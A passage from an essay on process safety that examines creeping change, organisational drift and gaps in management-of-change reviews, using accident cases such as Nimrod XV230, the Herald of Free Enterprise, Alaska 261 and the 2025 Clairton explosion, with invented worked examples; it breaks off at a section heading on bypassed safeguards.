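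The case includes both sources of creeping change. The tee-piece was an unreviewed change made before MOC existed, while the projects of the 1990s were planned and large. The two kinds could also interact, since even an engineer who carefully checked the removal of the valve against the drawings would have assumed a stronger joint than the one under the insulation. Staff would not normally fill in a change form for a start-up.

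BP's safety report, revised in 1997/98, described the controls on the unit as adequate. HSE considered this partly unjustified even then, and wrong by June 2000 because of the "cumulative effects" of unreliability, start-ups, vibration and unsupported pipework. HSE recommended regular process safety reviews that consider operating history, earlier risk assessments, incidents and modifications together. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws the narrower lesson that hazard analyses and MOC reviews should allow for the abnormal conditions that unreliable equipment creates. In 1998, reviewers would have had to consider what repeated failed start-ups might do to the old pipework at the back of the unit, which the project left largely unchanged.

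### Nimrod XV230: three design decisions and a rise in leaks

Goff and colleagues' first example is the loss of Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry, which published its report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009.

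In the executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave traces the accident to design flaws from three periods. In about 1969 the manufacturer fitted the cross-feed duct in a bay beside a fuel tank. In about 1979 its successor company connected an extra air-conditioning pack, and part of this addition was the most probable point of ignition. In about 1989 the same company fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment, and an overflow during refuelling was the most likely source of the fuel. The first two decisions thus created an ignition source, and the third created a new way for fuel to reach it.

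Engineers planned all three, and none was gradual or unseen. The duct was part of the original aircraft, so only the later two were modifications. On a strict reading of Goff and colleagues' definition, this part of the case is not creeping change. It belongs under accumulated approved changes, where each decision has its own purpose and the danger comes from their combination.

Goff and colleagues emphasise the fuel leaks instead. These rose fourfold between 1983 and 2006, to around 40 a year, and nobody noticed because nobody analysed the trend. Engineers regarded leaks on large, old aircraft as inevitable and dealt with each one separately. The rise fits the definition well, but its connection to the accident is less certain, because Haddon-Cave judged a leak from a fuel coupling only the second most likely source. The Chemical Engineer overstates this evidence by attributing the fire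 to the accumulation of leaks. They are better described as a warning that the RAF missed. KP4 found a similar weakness offshore. HSE's *Benefits of data management and data trending in the UK Continental Shelf* says companies there could make better use of trends in their data.

A check for one of these problems could easily have missed the other. An analyst who plotted the leaks might have recommended better couplings and left the refuelling system unchanged. An engineer who studied the three design decisions together could have found the fire hazard without knowing that leaks had become more common.

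The Ministry of Defence and its contractors did try to assess the whole aircraft. Between 2001 and 2005 they prepared a safety case, a document meant to identify and deal with every potentially catastrophic hazard. The manufacturer, by then BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire risk from the duct. The ministry's project team later classed that risk as tolerable. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. Nimrod therefore fits even the broader definition poorly, because people did assess the total, though very badly.

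### Does the term cover too much?

Goff and colleagues apply the term "creeping change" not only to modifications but also to corrosion, changes in the fluids a reservoir produces, new owners, the loss of experienced workers and shifts in culture. Gyenes (2020), in *Learning from creeping changes*, also includes normalisation of deviance, in which people come to see departures from their own rules as normal. Because every organisation changes over time, an investigator using a list this long could find creeping change behind almost any accident.

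The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open. Gyenes counts the company's new owner as a creeping change, although the takeover was a single event and she does not trace its effect on the ship. She also includes the lack of dividing walls on the car decks, though she acknowledges that nothing seems to have changed there. Her point about the doors is much stronger. On earlier ferries, the captain could see from the bridge whether the doors were open. A new design removed that view without a management-of-change review, and ships sometimes left port without anyone checking that the doors were closed. Both the design and the practice made it less likely that someone would notice an open door.

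It still makes sense to include more than equipment in the definition, because an alarm that goes unanswered twice as often has the same effect on accident frequency whether the cause is a worn bell or an overworked operator. A definition limited to hardware would also exclude the repeated start-ups at Grangemouth. Goff and colleagues observe that problems often arise when several types of change happen together, because their interactions are hard to assess.

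A workable compromise is to ask of any supposed case which safeguard or safe limit the changes affected in common, and whether anyone competently assessed their joint effect. The ferry's doors, the pipe at Grangemouth and the design of the Nimrod all pass this test. The takeover of the ferry company fails it unless someone can show what it weakened. The test is least reliable for broad changes such as staff cuts, which may slightly weaken many safeguards. In the earlier calculation, a single decision to cut maintenance would raise the risk eightfold if it doubled the failure probability of all three safeguards.

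## Why organisations drift: Rasmussen's migration model and its critics

Small changes are often more likely to weaken a safeguard than to strengthen it, so their effects don't cancel out. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered an explanation in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), drawing on decades of research at Risø National Laboratory. He argued that ordinary pressure to save money and effort pushes everyday practice towards the limit of safe operation. Safety researchers call this gradual movement drift.

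### Three boundaries and two pressures

Rasmussen pictured an organisation's way of working as a point moving inside three boundaries. The first is the point at which costs are so high that the company fails, and the second is the point at which the workload is more than staff can keep up. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, and an organisation that crosses it may have an accident.

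Inside these boundaries people have considerable freedom, because no instruction can foresee every situation. They try different ways of working, and Rasmussen compared the resulting variation to the random movement of gas molecules. But managers press for savings, and staff soon learn which methods take less effort. Both pressures move work away from bankruptcy and overwork, and so towards the boundary of acceptable performance.

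Steady pressure towards the boundary moves a plant further than random change does, and the gap widens as changes accumulate. Suppose each of two plants makes 100 changes of equal size, each moving it one step towards the boundary or one step away. In the first plant the directions are random, and it will typically end up about 10 steps (the square root of 100) from where it began, on either side. In the second, pressure sends 60 of the 100 changes towards the boundary, and the plant ends up 20 steps closer to it. After 400 changes in the same proportions, the distances are about 20 steps and 80 steps. The individual changes are the same size in both plants, so a reviewer who saw only one change could not tell which plant it came from.

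The people who make these decisions often work in different departments or companies. Rasmussen's diagram of the Zeebrugge ferry disaster shows a shipyard adding equipment, trucking companies overloading their vehicles and the ferry line carrying too many passengers, all of which made the ship less stable. Meanwhile, harbour design, time pressure and the crew's working patterns changed how the ship docked. Each decision saved something for whoever made it. How far each decision-maker could safely go depended on what the others had already done, since a heavily loaded ship has less room for error if it sails with its bow doors open. None of them could see in their daily work how all these decisions combined.

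Rasmussen also listed Flixborough among the accidents that came from systematic migration under cost pressure. This only partly fits the Court of Inquiry's account. Managers decided on the bypass at a single meeting, which was more a sudden change than a gradual drift. The habit of pouring nitrate-laden water over small leaks is closer to the migration Rasmussen described.

### Why nothing seems to happen when a safeguard goes

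Rasmussen pointed out that disabling one of several redundant safeguards usually has no immediate visible effect, because the others still work. Staff at plants with several layers of protection therefore get no feedback when a shortcut makes the plant slightly less safe. If they did, the organisation would probably stop taking shortcuts.

At least seven backup systems, including the refrigeration system, the vent gas scrubber and the flare tower, were out of operation before the gas release at Bhopal, according to *On the Edge*, a study of drift in American nuclear power plants (Marcus and Nichols, 1999). An internal examination of the plant had found 50 defects, all labelled "minor".

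In a hypothetical plant, a dangerous fault occurs once a year and three independent safeguards each fail one time in ten. With all three working, the plant can expect one accident in 1,000 years. With one disabled, it can expect one in 100 years. But a crew that works there for five years has a 99.5% chance of seeing no accident with all three safeguards working, and still has a 95% chance with one disabled. Five years without an accident are therefore almost no evidence that the disabled safeguard was unnecessary, though the crew will feel that they are. Even with two disabled, and an accident expected every ten years, about 61% of such crews would see no accident.

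Rasmussen concluded that where cost pressure dominates, redundant defences are likely to degenerate systematically over time. Eventually a normal variation in someone's behaviour sets off an accident. Investigators tend to focus on that act, but Rasmussen thought that if an extra safety measure had prevented it, another act would very likely have caused the same damage later.

### Challenger and Columbia: accepting damage by the rules

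The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed a related idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to close the joint, but after earlier flights engineers had found that gas had eroded some of the seals.

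Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" to describe how engineers came to treat erosion of the space shuttle's O-rings as ordinary. The original design allowed for no erosion. When some appeared, engineers analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and cleared the next flight. After the shuttle returned safely, they used that flight to support the same judgement when erosion recurred. They did this largely within NASA's rules, through its formal flight reviews. Process safety writers, including Gyenes, often use the phrase for people who depart from their own rules. Vaughan's finding is more troubling for management of change because it means that people can relax a standard through the review itself.

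Marcus and Nichols emphasise money instead. They note that NASA had cut safety spending heavily, that quality control staff at the Marshall Space Center fell from 615 to 88, and that managers insisted on launching after an engineer had warned against it. Both explanations may be right, but they call for different remedies. More inspectors would have helped if nobody had found the erosion, but they would have helped less once engineers had found it and accepted it.

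Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle in a similar way. A piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February 2003, killing another crew of seven. Foam had hit shuttles before, and NASA had come to see the damage mainly as something to repair between flights. Cooke was finishing *Learning from Incidents* (2003), a paper on how organisations learn from minor incidents, when the accident happened. From early information, Cooke suspected launch damage to the heat-protection tiles, which "had certainly happened many times in the past", and concluded that NASA had again failed to deal with its warnings. Investigators later found that the foam had broken a panel on the front edge of the wing rather than the tiles, but Cooke's point about repeated warnings still holds.

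### The Black Hawks: practice and procedure come apart

In April 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq by mistake, killing 26 people. Scott Snook, who analysed the accident, attributed it to practical drift, the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures" (quoted in ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules*).

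Snook's account has three elements: how closely units depend on one another, whether people act by the rules or by the needs of their task, and time. Planners write rules for situations in which every unit has to coordinate with the others. On most days, though, the units hardly interact, which ISHN calls loose coupling. A strict rule can then look like a nuisance, so each unit adapts it to its own work. Inside the no-fly zone in Iraq, the helicopter crews had come to use a different radio frequency from the fighters and an identification code meant for outside the zone. This did no harm until the helicopters and fighters were in the same place. The units then suddenly depended on each other, and each assumed that the others were still following the written plan.

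In a chemical plant, practical drift would produce mostly unreviewed changes, because nobody submits a form for a habit that makes sense locally. Snook also adds a cause that Rasmussen's account of pressure lacks, which is that the practices of groups that seldom meet can diverge simply because nothing corrects them. The helicopter crews were not obviously saving money or avoiding work.

### Alaska 261: approved one step at a time

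The safety researcher Sidney Dekker uses "drift into failure" to mean the slow movement of a whole system, including its regulators, towards the edge of its safety envelope. His example in *Why we need new accident models* is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. The angle of the aircraft's horizontal tail depended on a nut that travelled up and down a long screw, and the thread inside the nut had worn away.

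The screw needed regular grease, and mechanics also had to measure the play between nut and screw, which shows how much of the thread has gone. Over the years the airline did both less often. The figures from 1985 onwards are Alaska's, and some are approximate:

| Year | Flight hours between lubrications | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's early advice | 300–350 | 3,600 |
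| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 1996 | 2,550 | 9,550 |

No single step looks extreme compared with the one before. Several happened because the airline rescheduled a whole package of maintenance that included this task. Committees of manufacturers, operators and regulators shaped the maintenance standards, and the regulator agreed to the longer wear-check intervals. In MOC terms, these are accumulated approved changes. A reviewer who compared the 1985 wear-check interval with the manufacturer's 3,600 hours would have found that it was already longer.

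The changes in the two columns also compound each other. Between 1985 and 1996 the time between wear checks nearly doubled. If less frequent greasing also doubled the rate of wear (an invented figure), almost four times as much thread would wear away between checks. The longer greasing interval also made a missed lubrication more serious. Investigators found no evidence that mechanics had greased the screw adequately at the last scheduled date. Missing one lubrication leaves the screw without fresh grease for 700 hours under a 350-hour schedule, and for 5,100 hours under the 1996 schedule.

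Dekker attributes the drift to an imbalance in feedback. Managers can immediately measure the time and money a longer interval saves, but nobody can easily say how much it reduces safety. Ordinary reporting did not help either. Mechanics greased the screw through two small access panels, sometimes at night and in the rain, and measured the wear with a home-made tool, but they had always worked this way, so it did not seem worth reporting. They did not have to record their wear measurements, so the airline could not see a trend. In 1997 the play on the accident aircraft was exactly at the permitted limit of 0.040 inches. Six days later, after a second, more favourable measurement, the airline returned the aircraft to service.

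Dekker concludes from this that in very safe industries normal work, rather than incidents, precedes accidents, so incident reports are of doubtful value for improving safety further. That goes too far, because the eroded seals and the foam strikes were on record for years before the shuttles were lost, as was the repaired vibration damage at Grangemouth. People had these reports but failed to see what they meant when taken together.

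### Simulating the drift

Rasmussen presented his account as a diagram, which can hide contradictions. Morrison and Wears turned it into a system dynamics model, a set of equations for quantities that feed back on each other over time. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, their 2017 conference paper, became a journal article in 2021. In a variety of scenarios, their simulated organisation behaved as Rasmussen had described and ended up "flirting with the margin".

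In *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance*, Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues (2022) use equations to model an organisation's position as a point on a vertical scale, where higher means safer. Safety pressure pushes the point up and efficiency pressure pushes it down. Occasional excursions, which are temporary departures from the usual position, take it lower still. The true safety boundary lies near the bottom, but nobody knows exactly where until there is an accident, so the organisation draws a warning line some way above it. Crossing that line without an accident counts as a near miss.

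A near miss frightens people, which raises the safety pressure for a while, but it also teaches them that they can go lower than they thought and survive, so they move the warning line down. The same position then causes less alarm, the organisation settles nearer the boundary, and the next excursion goes deeper. Managers also shift the efficiency target, because they come to expect whatever the organisation has recently achieved.

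A simple example with invented numbers shows how moving the warning line can lead to an accident. The true boundary is at 0, the warning line starts at 10, and the company normally operates 5 above the line. Occasional excursions each take it 8 below its normal position. The first reaches 7, which is below the warning line but harmless. If the company lowers the line by 1.5 after each harmless excursion, the low points are 7, 5.5, 4, 2.5, 1 and then −0.5, so the sixth excursion is an accident. If it keeps the line at 10, the same excursions never go below 7.

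Nizar and colleagues tested another policy, keeping managers informed. They extended the model to shipping companies, where managers ashore may not hear about the shortcuts that an overworked crew takes at sea, and ran each version 100 times. Over 15 simulated years, companies whose managers saw only some of the excursions averaged 13.1 accidents, while those whose managers saw all of them averaged 7.8, or 41% fewer. Over a single year the averages were 0.40 and 0.26, and results varied so much between runs that one company could hardly have noticed the benefit.

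These numbers do not describe real ships. Nizar and colleagues chose the values on theoretical grounds and gave them no units, and the simulated rate of nearly one accident per company per year would be alarming in a real fleet. The simulations show that Rasmussen's account is internally consistent and which assumptions produce the result. They are not evidence that real organisations behave this way, because the tendency to lower the line after a harmless excursion is written into one of the equations.

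Such models are also rare. A database search reported in *Modelling and simulation of complex sociotechnical systems* found only seven simulations of safety. One was a case study of the 1992 explosion at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia, so even there the modeller started from a disaster and worked backwards.

### Drift at nuclear plants that had no accident

The most common criticism of drift is that investigators identify it by working backwards from accidents. Every organisation has a history of compromises, so investigators who look for drift only after an accident will always find some. They will never learn how many other organisations made the same compromises and came to no harm.

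Marcus and Nichols partly answered this by studying plants that stayed inside the boundary. As a sign of drift, they used what the US nuclear regulator calls significant events, such as unexpected plant responses, complicated shutdowns or the degradation of important safety equipment. In an earlier analysis they review, which covered 74 plants between 1980 and 1985, a low return on the utility's assets was followed by more significant events. Other work they review found that plants with more events also had more violations and produced less power. The regulator put the plants it considered worst on a watch list, and these plants raised their spending on operations and maintenance by 77% in the late 1980s, compared with 36% elsewhere. Across the industry, events became less frequent as spending grew.

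They also compared two plants of the same type and age, interviewing 24 managers and engineers in 1992 and 1994. One had an outstanding safety record. Its staff examined all major components every five years and maintained equipment more often than the vendor required. Staff at the other, one of the most troubled in the country, worked month by month and brought in new consultants after each embarrassment. Then both had their budgets cut, and the safer plant began to resemble the troubled one.

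This is better evidence than another accident report, and it suggests that drift can be reversed. Marcus and Nichols expect some organisations that near the boundary to have an accident and others to settle close by, return to where they were or end up safer than before. But they warn that the statistics rest on many variables and few plants. Poor earnings might lead to events, events might lead to shutdowns and poor earnings, or, as they acknowledge, both. The interviewees already knew how their plants had turned out. No plant had a major accident in those years, so nobody can say how close any of them came to the boundary.

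### Useful adaptations and boundaries nobody can locate

Departing from the rules can also make work safer. Rasmussen recognised this. He thought operators' violations were often quite rational, and noted that civil servants can go on strike simply by following their instructions to the letter. In aviation, the Flight Safety Foundation describes practical drift as movement that can go towards an accident or away from one.

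Pettersen, Schulman and Engen, in *Standardization of Safety and the Risk of Reliability Drift* (2016), describe a case in which local adaptation supports safety. A regional airline serves isolated towns on the Norwegian coast from very short runways. It accepts flight conditions and gives its pilots a degree of discretion that would be unacceptable elsewhere in aviation, yet its reliability record is comparable. The researchers connect this record with special equipment, crew training and a strategy for keeping drift in check, which they worry common European standards could undermine. An inspector who measured drift as distance from the standard rulebook would rate the airline as dangerous, and might make it dangerous by enforcing those rules.

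Pettersen and colleagues reserve the term "reliability drift" for adaptations that put continued reliable operation at risk. This definition is sensible but hard to apply, because someone has to identify those adaptations before anything goes wrong, and that requires some idea of where the boundary lies.

Marcus and Nichols found no single measure that rises steadily as an organisation approaches the border of safety, which they call as much a metaphor as a literal line. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, describes a similar problem in software, where engineers may express effort or remaining margin as shares of a whole. When one share falls, another must rise, so a monitor that looks for unusual figures can flag a safe trade-off as growing risk.

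Process plants are better placed than most organisations to detect drift. Rasmussen thought that for tightly structured systems like these, engineers could state the conditions for safe operation explicitly and then check them against data from the running plant. The outlet pipe in the earlier pump example has a rating of 22 bar, and the nut on the Alaska aircraft had a wear limit in thousandths of an inch. For looser kinds of work, he considered this still a research problem. Even in a plant, checks can take a long time to reveal a problem. A relief valve that fails on 1 in 100 demands will pass 20 tests in a row about 82% of the time, and one that fails twice as often will still pass all 20 about 67% of the time.

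### The next proposal

MOC reviewers judge the proposals that reach them but don't control the pressure behind them. If they reject the larger pump, the plant still needs 10% more solvent. The supervisor may then propose running the old pump faster, and later shortening the cleaning between batches. Some of these changes will be safe, but a company that wants more output will keep generating such proposals, while few people ever propose restoring some of the safety margin.

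The reviewers are under the same pressures as everyone else. Their managers can see the time saved when an approval takes a day instead of a week. Each approved change that does no harm also makes similar changes look more familiar, just as eroded seals came to look familiar to NASA's engineers.

Demanding better change management after every accident may miss the cause. Rosness (2016), in *The diversity of systemic safety drift*, was concerned that talk of drift encourages this stock response, and looked for more specific mechanisms in five investigation reports on Norwegian railways. In one of them, traffic outgrew the infrastructure and staff adapted to cope. The tracks and signals had not changed, so there was no modification to review. Rosness worked from accidents and incidents, so the study does not show how common this mechanism is, but a chemical plant whose orders rise year after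 year could easily drift in the same way.

Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns could solve the problem, because they work only while someone keeps pushing against the pressure for savings. Wider margins also tend to disappear as people adapt to them. He put more hope in making the boundary visible to the people who work near it. For MOC, that would mean recording with each approval what prompted the request and how much of the margin to a known limit the change uses up. If 40 of the last 50 approvals used up margin and 30 of those began with the same production target, a manager with authority over the target would have grounds to review it.

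That manager may also be causing the problem. In the nuclear study, the good plant moved closer to the limit of safe operation after a budget cut, and the American rule does not list budget cuts among the changes a company must review.

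## Changes that never enter review

A management-of-change (MOC) review begins when somebody fills in a form, and people do this only for things they recognise as changes. A fitter who replaces a worn valve sees the job as a repair, and an operator who finds a quicker way to clear a blockage sees it as solving a problem. Either may have altered a safeguard, but the change won't be reviewed because neither will fill in a form.

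### Parts, settings and limits

The pressure transmitters in Olsen's example entered the plant without review because staff took them for replacements in kind. Haste makes such mistakes more likely. Piong and colleagues found that after breakdowns, staff under pressure to restart simplified the risk assessment, skipped MOC or fitted substandard equipment. Of the 149 MOC failures in their accident sample, 46 came from changes made after breakdowns, second only to the 68 from requested modifications.

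Settings are even easier to change than parts. *A Hidden Risk*, a note from the process safety consultancy Primatech, lists small increases in alarm setpoints, often made to stop nuisance alarms, among typical creeping changes. Suppose a reactor heats up by 2°C a minute when its cooling fails, and its contents decompose uncontrollably at 170°C. An alarm at 150°C gives the operator 10 minutes to restore cooling, which takes 5 minutes. Over several years, staff raise the setpoint by 3°C four times. After the third increase the operator still has 5.5 minutes, but the fourth leaves 4 minutes, which is too short to restore cooling. The alarm will still pass every test, because it sounds at the temperature it is set to.

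A change to the control program can have the same effect. If, after the third increase, an engineer adds a one-minute delay to the alarm so that brief spikes don't set it off, the operator has 4.5 minutes. Someone who checks only the alarm temperature will miss the delay.

Some operating limits exist only in written procedures, so people can change them in practice without altering equipment. In 1999, the year before the Grangemouth fire, operators there fed torch oil, a fuel for heating the catalyst, into a vessel that was colder than the operating manual allowed. The oil did not ignite where it should have, and a cloud of its vapour later caught fire. According to Gyenes, the company had earlier considered a temperature interlock, which would have blocked the oil automatically, but decided that procedures gave enough control. Bypassing an interlock would have meant altering or disabling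 equipment, which is easier to recognise as a change than ignoring a line in a manual.

### Changes of staff

A reorganisation does not change how the plant looks. At Flixborough, managers decided on the bypass while the post of works engineer was vacant. Before the 1998 explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, the company had moved technical staff away from the site, so they were not available to give timely advice when the plant behaved abnormally. Piong and colleagues cite this move as a contributing factor in the accident.

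They attribute only 8 of their 149 MOC failures to organisational changes, and report that most managers underestimate such changes and are reluctant to review them. The low count is weak evidence that reorganisations are safe, because investigators can trace a burst pipe back to a modification much more easily than they can trace a slow response back to a staffing decision.

Piong and colleagues recommend reviewing skills and training needs before new people take over, especially their ability to recognise and handle abnormal situations. Gyenes would also put changes of management or ownership through MOC. Such a review works best if it starts from tasks, since a new organisation chart can have every post filled and still leave a task uncovered. For example, if a plant cuts its night shift from four operators to three, three may be enough on a normal night. But the hazard analysis may assume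 that in a fire one operator stays at the controls, one closes a valve outside, one starts the fire pumps and one checks that everybody has got out. A reviewer who checks these safeguards one at a time will find an operator available for each, and will miss that the shift is one person short unless they add up the tasks.

### Clairton: water in a gas valve

U.S. Steel's Clairton Coke Works, near Pittsburgh, heats coal to make coke for blast furnaces. This drives off coke oven gas, a toxic and flammable mixture that is more than half hydrogen, and the plant burns some of it to heat the ovens. On 11 August 2025 this gas exploded, killing two employees. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Coke Oven Gas Explosion at U.S. Steel Clairton Coke Works* (2026) traces the accident to an improvised way of cleaning a valve.

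The valve was on the pipe that supplied gas to a row of ovens called Battery 13. It dated from 1953 and had a cast-iron body and two parallel gates, which workers lowered by hand to close the pipe. The gas was only about 1 psi (0.07 bar) above atmospheric pressure, well below the valve's rating of 50 psi (3.4 bar). Residue from the gas collected on the seats, the surfaces the gates seal against, and sometimes kept valves from closing fully. When this happened, workers could not clear the pipe of gas for maintenance and had to cancel or extend the job.

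U.S. Steel had a written procedure for exercising valves, which means closing and reopening them to check that they move. It allowed workers to warm a valve with steam at up to 10 psi (0.7 bar) but did not explain how to clean the seats. Workers also used steam for cleaning, but it did not always work, so for at least three years they had sometimes pumped pressurised water into a port at the bottom of the valve, between the two gates. One worker told investigators that this had "become the status quo".

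The company had no written instructions for washing a valve, although its managers knew about the practice. A procedure they had approved for isolating a battery mentioned high-pressure washing as a way to deal with valve problems but did not explain how to do it.

In July 2025 an employee found gas leaking from a cracked valve further along the Battery 13 line. Nine U.S. Steel employees and three contractors met on 28 July to plan its replacement and approved a step-by-step procedure for isolating the line on 19 August. Their plan did not include exercising or washing the isolation valve, and none of the people who later washed it were at the meeting.

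On 11 August a supervisor, whom a witness described as the plant's "water washing expert", decided to check that the valve would close. The supervisor had ordered a pump truck from a cleaning contractor, MPW Industrial Services. MPW's job hazard analysis that day covered the everyday risks of cleaning work but not the danger of connecting a pump to equipment full of flammable gas.

Soon after 10:39 the crew began pumping in water while raising and lowering the gates. The water could flow away along the pipe when the gates were up, but once they were fully or almost fully down, they sealed off the space between them and trapped the water. The truck had a piston pump, which keeps pushing against a blockage and could produce far more than 50 psi. The crew had no pressure gauge on the valve and no device to relieve the pressure. The valve's body cracked all the way round, and about 19 pounds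 (9 kg) of gas escaped. The gas exploded at 10:47, 24 seconds after a worker called for an evacuation by radio. The two who died were in or near control rooms less than 20 feet above the gas pipes. Eleven other people were injured, five of them seriously.

The Board concluded that the crew could have done the work without breaking the valve if they had had a written procedure, and that a hazard analysis could have prevented the explosion. Its report does not discuss management of change (MOC), which is neither among the ten elements of process safety management that the Board found deficient nor among the OSHA citations that the report lists. U.S. Steel regarded this gas system as exempt from the US process safety rule, but the Board thinks the rule appears to apply. In August 2026 the company was still contesting OSHA's citations.

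In *Federal safety agency issues final report into 2025 blast that killed 2*, Raby (2026) quotes Board member Sylvia Johnson blaming "workers routinely performing a task incorrectly over a period of years". This criticism of the workers is harsh, because nobody had ever written down a correct way to do the task.

After the explosion, U.S. Steel replaced some of the damaged valves with new cast-iron ones, which the Board calls in-kind replacements. But OSHA defines a replacement in kind as one that satisfies the design specification, and the company's engineering documents from the 1990s specified steel bodies for gate valves of this size in coke oven gas. It is debatable whether those documents still counted as a specification, because engineers told the Board that the company did not enforce them. If they did count, a new valve identical to the old one would not be a replacement in kind,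 because the old one had never met the specification.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise: a door nobody could see from the bridge

On the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, the lost safeguard was the captain's view of the bow doors. Older ferries had visor doors, which lifted and could be seen from the bridge, so the captain could check that the crewman had closed them. The Herald had clam doors, which the captain could not see from the bridge, so the check was lost. If a crewman forgets to close the doors on one sailing in 1,000 and a captain who can see them would notice nine times out of ten (both figures are invented), losing the view makes a sailing with open doors ten times as likely.

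On 6 March 1987, the assistant bosun of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, who was responsible for closing its doors, was asleep in his bunk. The bosun was on the main deck but did not think closing them was his duty. The captain assumed all was well and sailed, and the ship capsized about four minutes after passing the harbour wall. The British government's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* puts the number of deaths at 193.

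Captains had noticed the problem and asked for indicator lights on the bridge. According to the Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'*, management rejected one request with the note "Nice, but don't we pay someone to do this?" The company knew of five earlier sailings with the bow doors open. The manager saw the light as a duplicate of the crewman, but it would have been a backup if the crewman failed to do his job.

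Gyenes criticises the lack of an MOC review for the new doors. It is not obvious what would have triggered one, because the doors changed as part of a new ship design, not through work on an existing ship. A reviewer would have had to compare the new ferry with its predecessors and ask what the old doors had done besides keeping water out. The captains' requests gave the company another chance to ask that question. Somebody had recognised the change by then, but the people with authority to act on it took no action.

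### Looking for changes that nobody reported

An auditor who reads only MOC files can judge the quality of the reviews but will not see changes that have no file. One of the measures Gyenes suggests, the number of open MOCs on safety-critical equipment, has the same limitation. She connects this measure with the ferry's doors, but it does not count changes that never entered MOC.

Auditors therefore need to compare the plant with records made for other purposes. Primatech recommends walking the site with the drawings, checking trends in settings and alarm limits, searching maintenance logs and interviewing experienced staff. Each method has blind spots:

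| Comparison | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance work orders with the MOC register | Parts of a different model, material or rating | Habits, and jobs recorded only as "valve replaced" |
| The plant with its drawings | Equipment that someone has added, removed or moved | Hidden parts, such as the Grangemouth tee-piece under its insulation |
| Control settings with approved values | Altered alarm limits, delays and disabled functions | Settings with no approved value on record |
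| Operators' accounts with written procedures | Shortcuts and improvised jobs | Practices that people conceal or no longer notice |

Interviewers will probably learn more by asking about problems than about compliance. Workers are likely to say yes to "Do you follow the procedure?", but asking "What do you do when this valve won't close?" might have brought up the washing at Clairton. Workers there described it freely to investigators afterwards, though workers may be more guarded with an auditor if they expect punishment.

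Primatech gives no figures for how many unreviewed changes these methods find, and OSHA's counts of MOC violations do not show what share of changes companies miss. A company can estimate its own miss rate from work orders. Suppose an auditor takes 200 at random, decides that 20 of them were changes, and finds no MOC for 8 of those 20. The miss rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Dividing by all 200 jobs would give a misleadingly low 4%, because 180 of them were not changes. With only 20 changes in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 20% and 64%.

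Comparing the unreviewed changes found by two methods gives a rough estimate of how many both missed, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose a walk round the plant finds 30 unreviewed changes, interviews find 20, and 6 are on both lists. The walk then found 6 of the 20 changes from the interviews, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all unreviewed changes, there are about 100. The two lists together contain 44, so about 56 remain undiscovered. This works only for changes that both methods could have found. Habits rarely show up on a walk, so including them in the interview list lowers the share that overlaps and makes the estimate too high.

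### How much should count as a change?

Defining "change" more widely would bring more changes into review, but it would also add to reviewers' workload. CSB wanted MOC to cover operating deviations as well as planned modifications, and Primatech would include routine operational adjustments. *A Novel Methodology for Auditing Management of Change (MOC) Program* (2018) points out that plants already generate a high volume of changes.

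Waiting times rise much faster than the number of requests. If requests arrive at random at an average of λ a week, and a team can review an average of μ a week, the simplest queueing model gives an average time from request to decision of

1 / (μ − λ) weeks

A team that can review 20 changes a week and receives 15 takes an average of 0.2 weeks, or one working day, to complete each review, including waiting time. If a wider definition of change raises the number received to 19, the average becomes a full week. At 20 or more, the backlog keeps growing.

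Staff who expect a long wait for review have a reason not to submit a change. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 changes a year could weaken a safeguard. A narrow definition of change covers 60 of them and staff submit 90% of those, so reviewers see 54. A wide definition covers 95, but if the delays reduce the share submitted to 55%, reviewers see only 52. They see more under the wide definition only if staff submit more than about 57% of what it covers. Piong and colleagues' findings on urgent repairs support the idea that people avoid MOC under time pressure, but they did not test whether a wider definition makes people avoid it more.

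A company can avoid much of this conflict by making it quick to report a change and reserving the full review for changes that need it. Staff would write a line or two in a log about anything that might be a change, and a trained screener would send whatever affects a safeguard or a safe limit to full review. At five minutes each, 100 entries a week would take the screener a little over eight hours. The screener will sometimes miss a dangerous change, but the entry stays in the log, where a later reviewer can find it.

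## Temporary changes and bypassed safeguards that stay

Some changes go into review with an end date. A plant may clamp a leaking pipe until the next shutdown, or switch off an alarm for an afternoon while a technician repairs it. The reviewer accepts the added risk because it should be brief. If nobody reverses the change, the plant keeps running in a condition that no one approved for the long term.

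The most direct case is a bypass, the deliberate disabling of a safeguard, usually for maintenance or to keep the plant running. (The Flixborough bypass was a pipe, not a bypass in this sense.)

### Switching off a safeguard

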